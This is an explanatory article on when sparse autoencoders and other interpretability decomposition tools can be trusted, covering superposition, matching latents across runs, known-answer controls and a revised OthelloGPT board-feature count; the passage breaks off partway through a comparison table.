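# Convergence checks for interpretability tools: when a trained decomposition can be trusted

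## What decomposition tools do and what it means for one to converge

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks. A large branch of it works by reverse engineering. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) breaks this process into three steps: splitting the network into simpler parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. Researchers mostly do the splitting with decomposition tools, which are trained methods that divide a network's activations (the vectors of numbers its layers produce as it processes an input) or its weights into pieces that people might be able to interpret. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network with one hidden layer.

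A finding from such a tool can reflect the network or just the tool. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good unit for the concept of refusing a harmful request, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text did. A researcher who looked only at the pretraining-text SAEs could have concluded that the language model had no such concept. A run can also go wrong because it stops too early, uses a badly chosen setting, contains a bug or starts from unlucky random weights. Researchers use convergence checks to catch these problems.

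### Superposition

Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed one way this can happen. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all at right angles to each other. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbors. This interference does little harm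 when features are rare, because they seldom occur together and a nonlinear function can filter out much of the noise.

The term "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three, and leaned toward defining a feature as any property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. Later papers separate what the network represents from what the tool finds. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) uses "feature" for a concept that an SAE may capture, and "latent" for a hidden unit of the SAE, which may or may not capture a feature. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction. Older papers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that every hidden unit captures something real.

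### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers build an SAE to undo the packing. It takes one activation vector h, turns it into a longer list z in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds an approximation ĥ from the few entries that remain. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the steps and the training loss in essentially this form:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

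ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (sparsity penalty on z)

The top line is the encoder. Each latent has an encoder direction, one row of W_enc. The encoder takes the dot product of that row with h and adds the latent's bias, so the result is large when h points along the encoder direction. The activation function σ then sets most of the results to zero. The next line is the decoder. Each latent also has a decoder direction, one column of W_dec, and the full set of these directions is the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation in z, sums the results and adds a fixed offset. In the loss, the squared error penalizes poor reconstruction, the other term penalizes a code that uses too much activation, and α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

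SAEs differ mainly in σ and the penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and an L1 penalty, the sum of the activations in z. It also fixes the length of every dictionary direction at one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. TopK needs no sparsity penalty and lets the researcher directly set L0, the average number of latents active on one input. With an L1 penalty, the researcher has to adjust α and check the resulting L0.

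A small example has activations with two numbers and an SAE with three latents. Let the decoder directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), and let each latent's encoder direction be the same as its decoder direction. Set every encoder bias to −0.2, the decoder bias to zero and α to 0.4. Now encode h = (3, 1):

- The dot products are 3, 1 and −2.6, and with the bias they become 2.8, 0.8 and −2.8.
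- ReLU removes the negative number, so z = (2.8, 0.8, 0). Two latents are active.
- The decoder returns 2.8 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (2.8, 0.8).
- The squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, the L1 penalty is 3.6, and the loss is 0.08 + 0.4 × 3.6 = 1.52.

With encoder biases of zero, the SAE would have rebuilt h perfectly, but its loss would have been higher, at 0.4 × 4 = 1.60. Training with an L1 penalty therefore favors activations that are slightly too small, which Gao and colleagues give as one reason to drop the penalty. A TopK version of the same SAE, with no biases and k = 1, keeps only the 3 and returns (3, 0), for a squared error of 1. With k = 2, it returns h exactly.

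Researchers often report reconstruction quality as explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation. If the average activation in the example were zero, that guess would have a squared error of 10 on h, so the ReLU code would leave 0.8% unexplained and the TopK code with k = 1 would leave 10%. In practice, researchers pool the errors over a large sample of inputs.

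The example used tied weights, meaning that each latent's encoder direction is the same as its decoder direction. Cunningham and colleagues tied their weights because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be nearly the same as the direction that defines it. They also wanted to halve the weights' memory use and to leave no doubt about which direction to interpret. With untied weights, the two directions are learned separately. Whether the weights are tied affects which latents training produces. Gao and colleagues start the encoder as a copy of the decoder and then let the two diverge during training.

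Some latents stop activating during training. A latent that doesn't activate over a long stretch of data is called dead, and it adds nothing to the decomposition. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads).

A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, and papers differ in which of those choices they vary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed the starting weights and fed every SAE the same data in the same order. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) also includes two runs with the same starting weights but different data orders.

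### Comparing two dictionaries

The latents of an SAE come in no particular order. As Paulo and Belrose point out, shuffling them gives weights that look quite different but compute exactly the same function. So comparing two SAEs has to start with matching the latents of one to those of the other.

The usual way to compare two directions is cosine similarity, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Two common rules use these similarities to pair directions across dictionaries. Best match pairs each direction in dictionary A with the most similar direction in dictionary B, so several directions in A can share a partner. One-to-one matching allows each direction only one partner, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity.

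The rules can disagree with as few as three directions. The table gives the cosines between two small dictionaries.

| | b1 = (1, 0, 0) | b2 = (0, 1, 0) | b3 = (0, 0, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a1 = (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 = (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| a3 = (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Best match sends both a1 and a2 to b1, and a3 to b3. All three cosines clear a cutoff of 0.7 and average 0.93, so the results don't show that dictionary A has no good version of b2. One-to-one matching has to pair a2 with b2, at a cosine of 0.6, so only two of the three pairs clear the cutoff and the average falls to 0.87. Running best match in the other direction also shows the problem, since the closest match to b2 in dictionary A is a2, again at 0.6. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* uses best match in both directions and averages the two results.

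On real SAEs, the choice of rule seems to matter less than the example suggests. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of matching latents under either rule. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the sets of latents that each rule counts as matched and found that the intersection was 97.8% of the size of the union. Both checks compared SAEs of equal width that differed only in their seeds. A dictionary with many near-duplicates could give results more like those in the table.

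What the authors do with the cosines afterwards varies much more. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, average them over the best one-to-one matching M:

score = (1/n) × max over M of Σ |cos(a_i, b_j)|

where n is the size of the smaller dictionary. The absolute value makes opposite directions count as a match, which is generous when activations cannot be negative. Paulo and Belrose instead count a latent as shared only if the encoder directions and the decoder directions, matched separately, both lead to the same counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this strict count beside two looser measures based on best match, the average cosine and the share above 0.7.

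Papers also differ in the cutoff and the denominator they use. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* uses a cutoff of 0.9 and leaves out latents that never became active in training, while *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a cutoff of 0.7 and normally divides by all latents, including dead ones. "30% of latents match" can therefore mean quite different things in two papers. Any such figure also needs to be compared with a random null, the score that random directions would get, because even a random direction has a closest neighbor.

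The cosine between two latents' decoder directions also compares only what they write, not when they are active. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can match completely in one respect and not at all in the other, even in SAEs that reconstruct their inputs perfectly. Two latents can have identical decoder directions but never be active on the same input, as happens when an SAE splits one feature between two latents that cover different contexts. They can also be active on exactly the same inputs, with activations in a fixed ratio, but have orthogonal decoder directions.

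### Three meanings of "converged"

Someone who asks whether an SAE has converged may be asking whether its training measures have stopped changing, whether independent runs find the same latents, or whether those latents match the features the network represents.

Settled training measures are the easiest to check, because a researcher can watch the loss, explained variance and L0 level off, though this can take a lot of data. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for them to level off grows roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.6 for GPT-2 small and 0.65 for GPT-4, so doubling the dictionary takes about one and a half times the data. Checking agreement requires training the SAE more than once. Correctness is the hardest to check, because nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model. Researchers can test it directly only on synthetic data,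 where they choose the features.

Two SAEs can do about equally well on a training measure such as reconstruction and still learn largely different directions. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data from the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. At 50 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to the reference, but for one SAE type (BatchTopK, which applies the TopK limit across a batch of inputs rather than to each one) only 29% of latents met the strict shared criterion. These runs differed in the amount of data, so the result does not measure agreement between two runs on the same data with different seeds.

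Ghosh and colleagues also work out when the directions should agree. They prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data and an SAE trained on all of it will end up with the same directions as the data grows, under four conditions:

- Both runs have the same objective.
- The loss measured on each sample approaches the true average loss.
- Training actually reaches the best solution for its data.
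- The objective is identifiable, which means that it has only one best solution, apart from the order of the latents.

A flat loss curve doesn't establish either of the last two. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) gives reason to doubt that training reaches the best solution. The experiment packed 256 known features into 64 dimensions and trained 200 plain ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, under ten combinations of settings. Reconstruction was nearly perfect in every case, but no SAE recovered all 256 features. For a typical feature, the closest latent had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 required to count as recovery.

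Plascencia doubled the length of the 20 runs from the combination with the best alignment, from 200,000 updates to 400,000, but the typical cosine rose only from 0.727 to 0.729. The runs may not have reached the best solution for the objective. Some features occurred only alongside another feature, and in a simple two-feature case the best solution is known to merge such pairs into one direction, yet no run produced a merged pair. Only one combination got the longer training, and the SAEs lacked the measures against dead latents that newer designs include, so the result may not carry over to those designs.

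If training reaches the best solution and there is only one, independent runs will agree. But they could all be wrong, and new seeds would not reveal it, because the solution with the lowest loss need not be the true set of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show this in a toy model with five known features, of which two are active on an average input. They started an SAE from the correct dictionary but set its L0 slightly too low, at 1.8. During training, four of the latents picked up a component of the fifth feature, which was correlated with their own features. They prove that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so training will not settle there from any starting weights.

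Runs can also disagree even when each is close to the truth. Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 latents to learn 80 synthetic features. The matching score was 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 between runs. They attribute the gap to the spare latents, because several can match one feature about equally well and each run ends up with a different selection. Part of the gap may also come from the score itself. Because n is the size of the smaller dictionary, the comparison with the true features counts only the 80 latents in the best matching, while the comparison between runs counts all 160. Either way, low agreement between runs of an SAE with spare latents does not show that it missed the features.

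## A toy network whose undertraining looked like superposition

Like the decomposition, the network being decomposed can be undertrained. In July 2026, a researcher ran into this problem while rebuilding the toy models of superposition from scratch. In one setting, most of the network's features seemed to share dimensions even though they didn't need to, but the sharing disappeared with longer training.

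### The model and its measure of sharing

The model is the one that Elhage and colleagues introduced. Its input x is a list of feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into a vector h, which usually has fewer dimensions, and then tries to rebuild x:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The network stores feature i in the direction of column W_i of the matrix W. It uses the same columns to read the features back out, so overlapping columns cause interference.

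Feature dimensionality measures how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. The reproduction gives it as

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i. If W_i has length 1 and is at right angles to every other column, the sum is 1 and so is D_i. If one other column of length 1 points in exactly the opposite direction, the sum is 2 and D_i is 1/2. Elhage and colleagues call two such features an antipodal pair. In the pentagon arrangement, each feature has a dimensionality of 2/5.

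The original formula differs slightly, because it scales W_i to length 1 in the denominator. The two formulas agree for columns of length 1 but not for features the network has barely learned. Suppose W_i has length 0.1 and another column of length 1 points the same way. The original formula gives 0.01 / (0.01 + 1), or about 0.01, which is correct for a nearly missing feature. The reproduction's formula gives 0.01 / (0.0001 + 0.01), or about 0.99, which looks like a feature with its own dimension. Anyone who uses the reproduction's formula also has to check the lengths of the columns.

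### Twenty features in twenty dimensions

The researcher included a case with 20 features and 20 dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that features can all be at right angles when they don't outnumber the dimensions. Here the network can rebuild every input perfectly by giving each feature its own dimension and setting b to zero. Overlapping columns always cause some reconstruction error, because any two features sometimes occur together. The best solution therefore has no superposition, whatever the sparsity.

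After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features appeared superposed at a sparsity of 0.95, and about 82% at 0.99. The effect disappeared when the researcher increased training to 8,000 steps. It would have been easy to mistake for real superposition, which also increases with sparsity.

Random starting weights probably explain why an unfinished network looks superposed. Two random directions in 20 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/20. If all 20 columns start with the same length, the other 19 add about 0.95 to the sum in the original formula, so a typical feature starts with a dimensionality of about 1/1.95, or 0.51, which is close to the 0.5 of an antipodal pair. Until training removes these overlaps, the measure can show sharing that the network never learned.

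Rare features make this slow. At a sparsity of 0.99, a feature appears in 1% of samples, so 1,500 steps give it roughly the exposure that 15 steps would give a feature that is always present. At 0.95, the equivalent is 75 steps. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, derive this kind of relationship for a simple linear network without superposition. The strength s_i with which it has learned feature i after time t is

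s_i(t) = a_i (1 − e^(−ηλ_i t))

where a_i is the target strength, η is the learning rate and λ_i grows with how often the feature appears. A feature that is 100 times rarer takes 100 times as long to reach the same fraction of its target.

*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example. After t steps with step size α, a feature with frequency π has (1 − απ)^t of its initial error left. For α = 0.1, a feature that is always present has 21% left after 15 steps. A feature with a frequency of 1% has 22% left after 1,500 steps and 0.03% after 8,000.

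The toy network doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly. By the same count, 8,000 steps at a sparsity of 0.99 are equivalent to 80 steps, barely more than the 75 that left 8% of features superposed at 0.95, yet the longer run removed the effect. One reason may be that the reproduction's training code uses Adam, which rescales each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients. Kunstner and colleagues show that this makes learning much less sensitive to frequency. Another complication is that when two columns have a negative dot product, the output ReLU removes the interference if only one feature is active, so the network makes an error only when both are present. At a sparsity of 0.99, a given pair occurs together in 1 sample in 10,000. The count of 15 steps explains why rare features need longer training, but researchers can't use it to calculate how long is enough.

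In this case, the network being studied was itself undertrained. An SAE trained on its activations could have converged, given consistent results across seeds and correctly described overlapping directions, and the conclusion about superposition would still have been wrong. The same kind of fault affected OthelloGPT, a network trained on moves in a board game.

### Controls with a known answer

The researcher could recognize the error because the right answer was known from geometry before training started. A loss curve is a less reliable check. Elhage and colleagues tracked a toy model in which features jumped suddenly from one dimensionality to another. The loss dropped at each jump, but once only very slightly, so a flat stretch in the loss curve can come before another change in the geometry.

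Training for more steps does not always solve the problem, either. Elhage and colleagues had such difficulty optimizing models with two hidden dimensions that they trained each one several times and kept the lowest-loss solution. For one set of five-neuron models, they trained 1,000 copies of each. They could also check some results against theory. With two features and one dimension, the network can store either feature alone or both in opposite directions, and they calculated the exact loss of each option.

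The control should use the same sparsity, optimizer and number of steps as the experiment. Passing at a sparsity of 0.99 is little evidence about a run at 0.999, where features are ten times rarer. The control should also be hard enough that an undertrained network would fail it. With 1,500 steps at a sparsity of 0.95, the problem affected only about one feature in twelve.

Researchers can test interpretability methods in the same way. Sharkey and colleagues describe benchmarks in which researchers compile a simple program into a network's weights, so they know exactly what the network computes. The known answer can also be "nothing". *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from physics, where a common test of a simplified description is whether its current values predict its future values. A description that maps every state of a system to zero passed this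 test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. It passed because its value never changes, even though it contains no information about the system.

### Latents that match a feature but never activate

The July 2026 reproduction also tested SAEs on a toy network that packed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. For each feature, the researcher found the latent whose decoder direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to it, and counted the feature as recovered if that similarity was at least 0.90. Because a decoder direction shows only what a latent adds to the SAE's output, the researcher also intervened on the matched latents.

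The researcher gave the network inputs with only one active feature, encoded the hidden activations with the SAE, ablated the matched latent by setting it to zero, decoded the result and ran it through the network's output stage. If the latent carries the feature, the output for that feature should fall and the other outputs should barely change. The researcher divided the fall by the average change in the other outputs and called the ratio specificity. A ratio near 1 means the ablation changed that feature's output about as much as it changed the others on average.

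For steering, the researcher instead started with inputs that lacked the feature, forced the latent on and measured how much the feature's output rose. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) steer a language model. They encode its activations for a prompt, find the highest activation of any latent and add a multiple of that value to the chosen latent. They then decode the result and let the model continue from there.

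A known-answer test exposed a bug in the first steering code. Matching by absolute cosine ignores sign, but steering has to push in the correct direction. On a test model whose true match pointed in the opposite direction, the code pushed the wrong way, the output ReLU cut the result to zero, and the measured effect was exactly 0. Without the test, the bug could have been mistaken for a latent with no effect.

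The researcher ran the tests on two TopK SAEs, one with k = 4, which recovered all 22 features, and one with k = 13, a deliberately poor setting. With k = 4, the matched latent never activated for 2 of the 22 features, even though both cosines were above 0.9999. With k = 13, it never activated for 17.

The paper's abstract presents the 17 as part of a group that had passed the recovery test, and this is misleading. Across three seeds, SAEs with k = 13 recovered only about 11% of the features, so most of the 17 were just the nearest latent available. One of them did pass, at a cosine of 0.92. The researcher later retrained both SAEs with code that made runs repeatable, and the result for the poor one changed a great deal:

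| | k = 4 | k = 13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First run: matched latent never activates | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| Second run: features recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Second run: recovered, but latent never activates | 2 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Second run: median ablation specificity | 134 | 68 |

### Two explanations for inactive latents

The researcher calls a matched latent inert if it never activates for its feature, and distinguishes two causes. Structural inertness comes from antipodal pairs, which are features the toy network stores in almost exactly opposite directions. In the better SAE, one latent was the best match for both features of such a pair, 1 and 8. It activated on every sample of feature 1 and none of feature 8, so ablating it did nothing to feature 8. Yet forcing it to a negative value raised feature 8's output, with a specificity of 310. All five inert matches in the second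 run had this form. According to the paper, better training can't remove them, because the SAE has learned one latent for the line each pair shares.

That explanation leaves open what reconstructs feature 8, since this SAE can't produce negative activations by itself. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that a non-negative SAE needs two decoder directions to represent an opposite-pointing pair, and *AbsTopK* (2025) describes the alternatives as splitting a two-way concept into two latents or losing one side of it. With 128 latents for 32 features, the SAE had plenty of room for both directions. It may well have had a latent for feature 8 whose cosine was slightly lower than 0.9997, in which case matching by absolute cosine picked the wrong latent. If it had none, it missed feature 8. Matching again with signed cosines would show which happened. In SAEs trained on real language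 models, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found opposite-pointing pairs among the latents that activate most often, so the same kind of wrong match is possible there.

Competitive inertness occurs when a latent points roughly the right way but repeatedly falls outside the k largest activations. The researcher attributes most of the 17 failures in the first run to it. Tiny rounding differences can also determine whether a latent counts as inert. On a Windows build of the same software, the poor SAE had 19 recovered features and 4 inert matches instead of 18 and 3, because one latent was very close to both cutoffs. Neither kind of inertness is quite the same as feature absorption, in which a latent fails to activate for its concept because a more specific latent activates instead.

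### From toy networks to language models

The researcher then tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts. For each concept, they wrote eight prompts that contained it and eight that didn't, and used the difference between the two sets' average activations as the concept's direction. Even with the cutoff lowered to 0.5, only 7 concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents never activated for its concept.

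One in seven is 14%, but a standard 95% interval runs from below 1% to 58%. For the 2 of 22 in the better toy SAE, it runs from about 1% to 29%, and even that interval assumes the features are independent, though they came from a single trained network. The GPT-2 concept directions may also be poor, since the same latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. These results show that a high cosine can go with an inactive latent, but not how often this happens.

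*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tests a related problem on a larger scale. It uses SAEs trained on two layers of each of two small Pythia language models, and examines latents that activate unusually often before a particular token. Ablating such a latent should hurt the prediction of that token more than other predictions. It did for 45% of 405 latents, compared with 0.5% of control latents that had similar activity but a different associated token. So a latent's association with a token was informative, but more than half of the latents failed the test.

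The test itself may have caused some of those failures. The experiment included directions that, by construction, should have affected the chosen token. Ablation detected 90% of them in the smaller model but often had the wrong relative effect in the larger one, so a failure there is hard to interpret. Ablation supported 40% of the latents in the smaller model, where the test worked. Activating latents where they were normally inactive supported 65% of them across both models.

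The latents that detect a concept can also differ from the ones that produce it. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of two Gemma-2 models, 6,800 in all. They scored each latent on whether the tokens that activated it matched the tokens its decoder direction pointed to, and on whether steering with it made those tokens more likely. Few latents scored high on both. Detection was strongest in early layers, and influence on the output was strongest in later ones. Discarding latents with little influence on the output improved steering performance two- to threefold. Using a latent for monitoring therefore requires evidence that it activates when the concept is present, while using one for steering requires evidence that forcing it on changes the output.

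## OthelloGPT: a count of board features that rose from 9 to 33

OthelloGPT lies between a toy network and a language model. It has the same kind of architecture as a language model, but it reads the moves of a board game. Researchers can test whether its activations contain the state of the board and then count how many board features an SAE finds. In early 2024, a researcher did this and reported 9 out of 180 features. After readers suggested changes to the setup, the count rose to 33.

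### Probes as an answer key

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change color. Li and colleagues trained the original OthelloGPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers, and it receives only the moves, not the board.

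Researchers read the board from the activations with probes, which are classifiers trained on labeled examples. The first successful probes were nonlinear, according to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024). Later work found that linear probes, which only detect directions, do well if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Each of the 64 squares then has three possible states (empty, the current player's disc or the opponent's disc), which makes 192 board features.

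*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the network stores the board more than once. Linear probes on layer 5 classified squares with 99.4% accuracy. After the experimenters removed the probes' directions from the activations and trained new probes, accuracy fell to 33%, no better than guessing among three options. So an SAE that misses these directions can't have found a second linear copy of the board in that layer.

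The probes don't show that the network organizes the board by single squares, because a probe is trained to find whatever the researcher labels. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colors are distinct concepts, and it proposes a probe that builds each board feature from a vector for the square and a vector for its state. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained a probe of this kind in *From States to Dynamics*. Their probe reached 99.2% accuracy with 58% as many parameters as ordinary linear probes, which reached 99.4%. The 192 directions therefore share a good deal of structure.

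### The first count

For the 2024 count, a researcher trained a new copy of OthelloGPT on 640,000 games, then trained probes and an SAE on its layer-6 activations. The probes worked well for every square except the four in the center, which are already full when the game starts. Removing the 12 features for those squares left the list of 180.

The SAE had 1,024 latents, a ReLU activation function, an L1 penalty, tied weights and no decoder bias. The researcher trained it on 52 positions from each of 100,000 games, or about 5.2 million distinct activations. Training ran for four epochs, or passes through the data.

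The researcher used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to decide whether a latent detected a board feature. This is the probability that the latent is more active on a random position that has the feature than on a random position that lacks it, with ties counting as half. Suppose a latent's activations are 5, 3 and 2 on three boards where a square is empty, and 4 and 1 on two boards where it is full. If we pair each board where the square is empty with each board where it is full, the first has the higher activation in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A latent that carries no information about the feature scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The researcher required a score above 0.9, and all 180 probe directions met this requirement.

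Nine latents passed, and all nine detected whether a square was empty. The best latent for a disc's color reached only 0.86 and was for a corner, while the best away from the corners reached 0.83. Empty squares and the color of corner discs are relatively easy to detect, because a square outside the center is empty until someone plays on it and a disc in a corner can never change color.

The usual training measures were only a weak sign of a problem. The SAE left 17% of the variance unexplained, which is a lot, but only 0.2% of its latents were dead. Its L0 was about 122. The researcher considered this acceptable because an SAE that split the board perfectly into squares would have 64 active latents on every board, plus any for other features.

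### What raised the count to 33

Readers of the study objected to the choice of layer, the tied weights and the missing decoder bias. The researcher trained SAEs on other layers and found the most board features in layers 2 and 3, with up to 30 in layer 3. The researcher then untied the weights and reported a small improvement, mostly in layers 2 to 4, with a corrected total of 33. By these figures, the change of layer accounts for about 21 of the 24 additional features and untying for about three. A difference of three could easily be noise, since the researcher didn't report repeating the layer-3 runs with other seeds.

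A follow-up by Quaisley used the same network, layer 3 and the same amount of data, with untied weights and a decoder bias. The SAE found 29 board features. Quaisley also noticed that the earlier count of 33 was a count of latents, so a board feature with two latents was counted twice. "33 of 180" therefore slightly overstates the share of board features found. The follow-up's count of latents was 35, which is close to 33 and suggests that the missing decoder bias had made little difference.

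Quaisley then kept the data fixed and changed how the SAE enforced sparsity. The table gives the best SAE of each kind, counting each board feature once.

| Sparsity method | Board features found | Unexplained variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | not given |
| L1 penalty | 29 | not given |
| Smooth approximation of an L0 penalty | 38 | 7.9% |
| Hoyer-Square penalty, a ratio of two sums of activations | 21 | 7.7% |
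| Penalty on all but the k largest activations | 28 | 12.3% |
| TopK | 34 | 13.2% |
| Leaky TopK, which shrinks the smaller activations but keeps them | 45 | 13.2% |
| Leaky TopK with a different k for each input | 43 | 18.5% |

The SAE with the lowest unexplained variance found the fewest board features of any SAE with a sparsity method, and the one with the highest unexplained variance found the second most. This is partly because the SAEs differed in sparsity, and a denser code makes reconstruction easier. Quaisley also tried several settings for each method and reported the best count, so small differences between rows mean little. The SAE with no sparsity method is a useful control, because its result shows that reconstructing the activations isn't enough for an SAE to find these features.

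The researcher put the corrected count at the top of the study and softened its main claims, but a November 2026 paper by Cao and colleagues still cites the study with the original count, "9/180", in its title.

### Why so many features were missing

Even the corrected SAE missed more than 80% of the board features on the list. Four possible reasons came up in the discussion of the study: the wrong layer, an undertrained OthelloGPT, an undertrained SAE, and features that don't correspond to single squares.

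The choice of layer clearly mattered, even though probes could still recover the board from later layers. Cao and colleagues measured probe accuracies of 99.4% to 99.5% in layers 5, 6 and 7. A reader who had trained SAEs on the original OthelloGPT suggested that the final layers mainly need to represent which moves are legal, so simple facts about squares become less prominent there. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, saw this pattern in a smaller Othello network with six layers. Their dictionaries had many latents for the current board in the middle layers, while latents for empty squares and legal moves were common in the last layer. They found every type of feature that probes had found, but didn't count how many of each.

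The researcher's copy of OthelloGPT was also much worse than the original. About 5% of its predictions were illegal moves, compared with 0.01% for the original, and its probes had an error rate of 10%, compared with 0.5% in earlier work. A poor network might represent the board too weakly for an SAE to pick up, but this is unlikely to explain the low count in layer 6. Another group had trained SAEs on that layer of the original network, with several widths and L1 penalties, and reported extremely similar results. The group didn't publish figures, so it's unclear whether a better network would have added a few features.

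The evidence that the SAE was undertrained is indirect. The final SAE, trained for four epochs, achieved a better combination of sparsity and reconstruction than any of the one-epoch SAEs the researcher had trained to choose the L1 penalty. One reader took this as a sign that training had stopped too early and recommended 10 to 100 times more data. The researcher planned to try this, but the published corrections don't include such a run, so nobody has shown whether longer training alone would have raised the count. The amount of data wasn't the only limit, because Quaisley raised the count from 29 to 45 with the same games by changing the sparsity method.

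The agreement with the other group doesn't settle this either, because two groups that both stop training early can get the same wrong answer. Another reader mentioned that SAEs for OthelloGPT take about ten minutes to train, so short runs may have been common.

The researcher's own check with ten seeds has the same weakness. Each run had different starting weights and a different data order, and the SAEs repeatedly found features for the corners and for the ring of squares around the center, so the low count did not come from one unlucky start. But all ten runs used the same layer, network, width and games. Changing the layer later more than tripled the count, an increase that running more seeds could not have revealed.

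Cao and colleagues warn that changing the seed does not count as a replication on one public Othello dataset. They found that reshuffling it with a different seed replaced about 80% of the games they drew, but the new games still came from the same small part of a sorted file.

### Latents for groups of squares

The remaining explanation is that the SAE had found board features that were not on the list. The researcher noticed a latent that was strongly active when five squares in a line, F2 to F6, all held white discs, and weakly active when the squares next to them, E2 to E6, were all white. He and his colleagues describe a latent that represents the state of six squares at once.

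An L1 penalty encourages such combinations. Suppose the directions for two squares are at right angles, and both features are present with strength 1. Two single-square latents would each have an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2. One latent that points halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. This favors the combined latent if the two features often occur together. Othello boards have many lines of discs in one color, because each move turns over whole lines. One reader pointed out that if this is the main reason for the missing features, better training might not add many single-square latents, but different data might.

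This explanation fits the gaps that remained after the corrections. Even in layer 3, the researcher found only one feature for the ring of squares just inside the edge of the board, and untying the weights didn't help. If the explanation is right, combinations of latents should classify squares well even where single latents do not, as another reader predicted at the time.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

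Karvonen and colleagues published measures that distinguish these two possibilities. They trained more than 500 SAEs on the original OthelloGPT and a similar number on a network that reads chess games. Their Othello experiments used layer 6, as the 2024 count did, but differed from it in nearly every other way.

| | The 2024 count | Karvonen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | New copy, 5% illegal moves | Original, 0.01% illegal moves |
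| Latents | 1,024 | 4,096 or 8,192 |
| Weights | Tied, no decoder bias | Untied, with a decoder bias |
| Training data | 5.2 million activations, four times each | 300 million tokens |
| Board features | 180, including empty squares | 128, without empty squares |
| Measure | Number of latents with AUROC above 0.9 | Coverage and board reconstruction |

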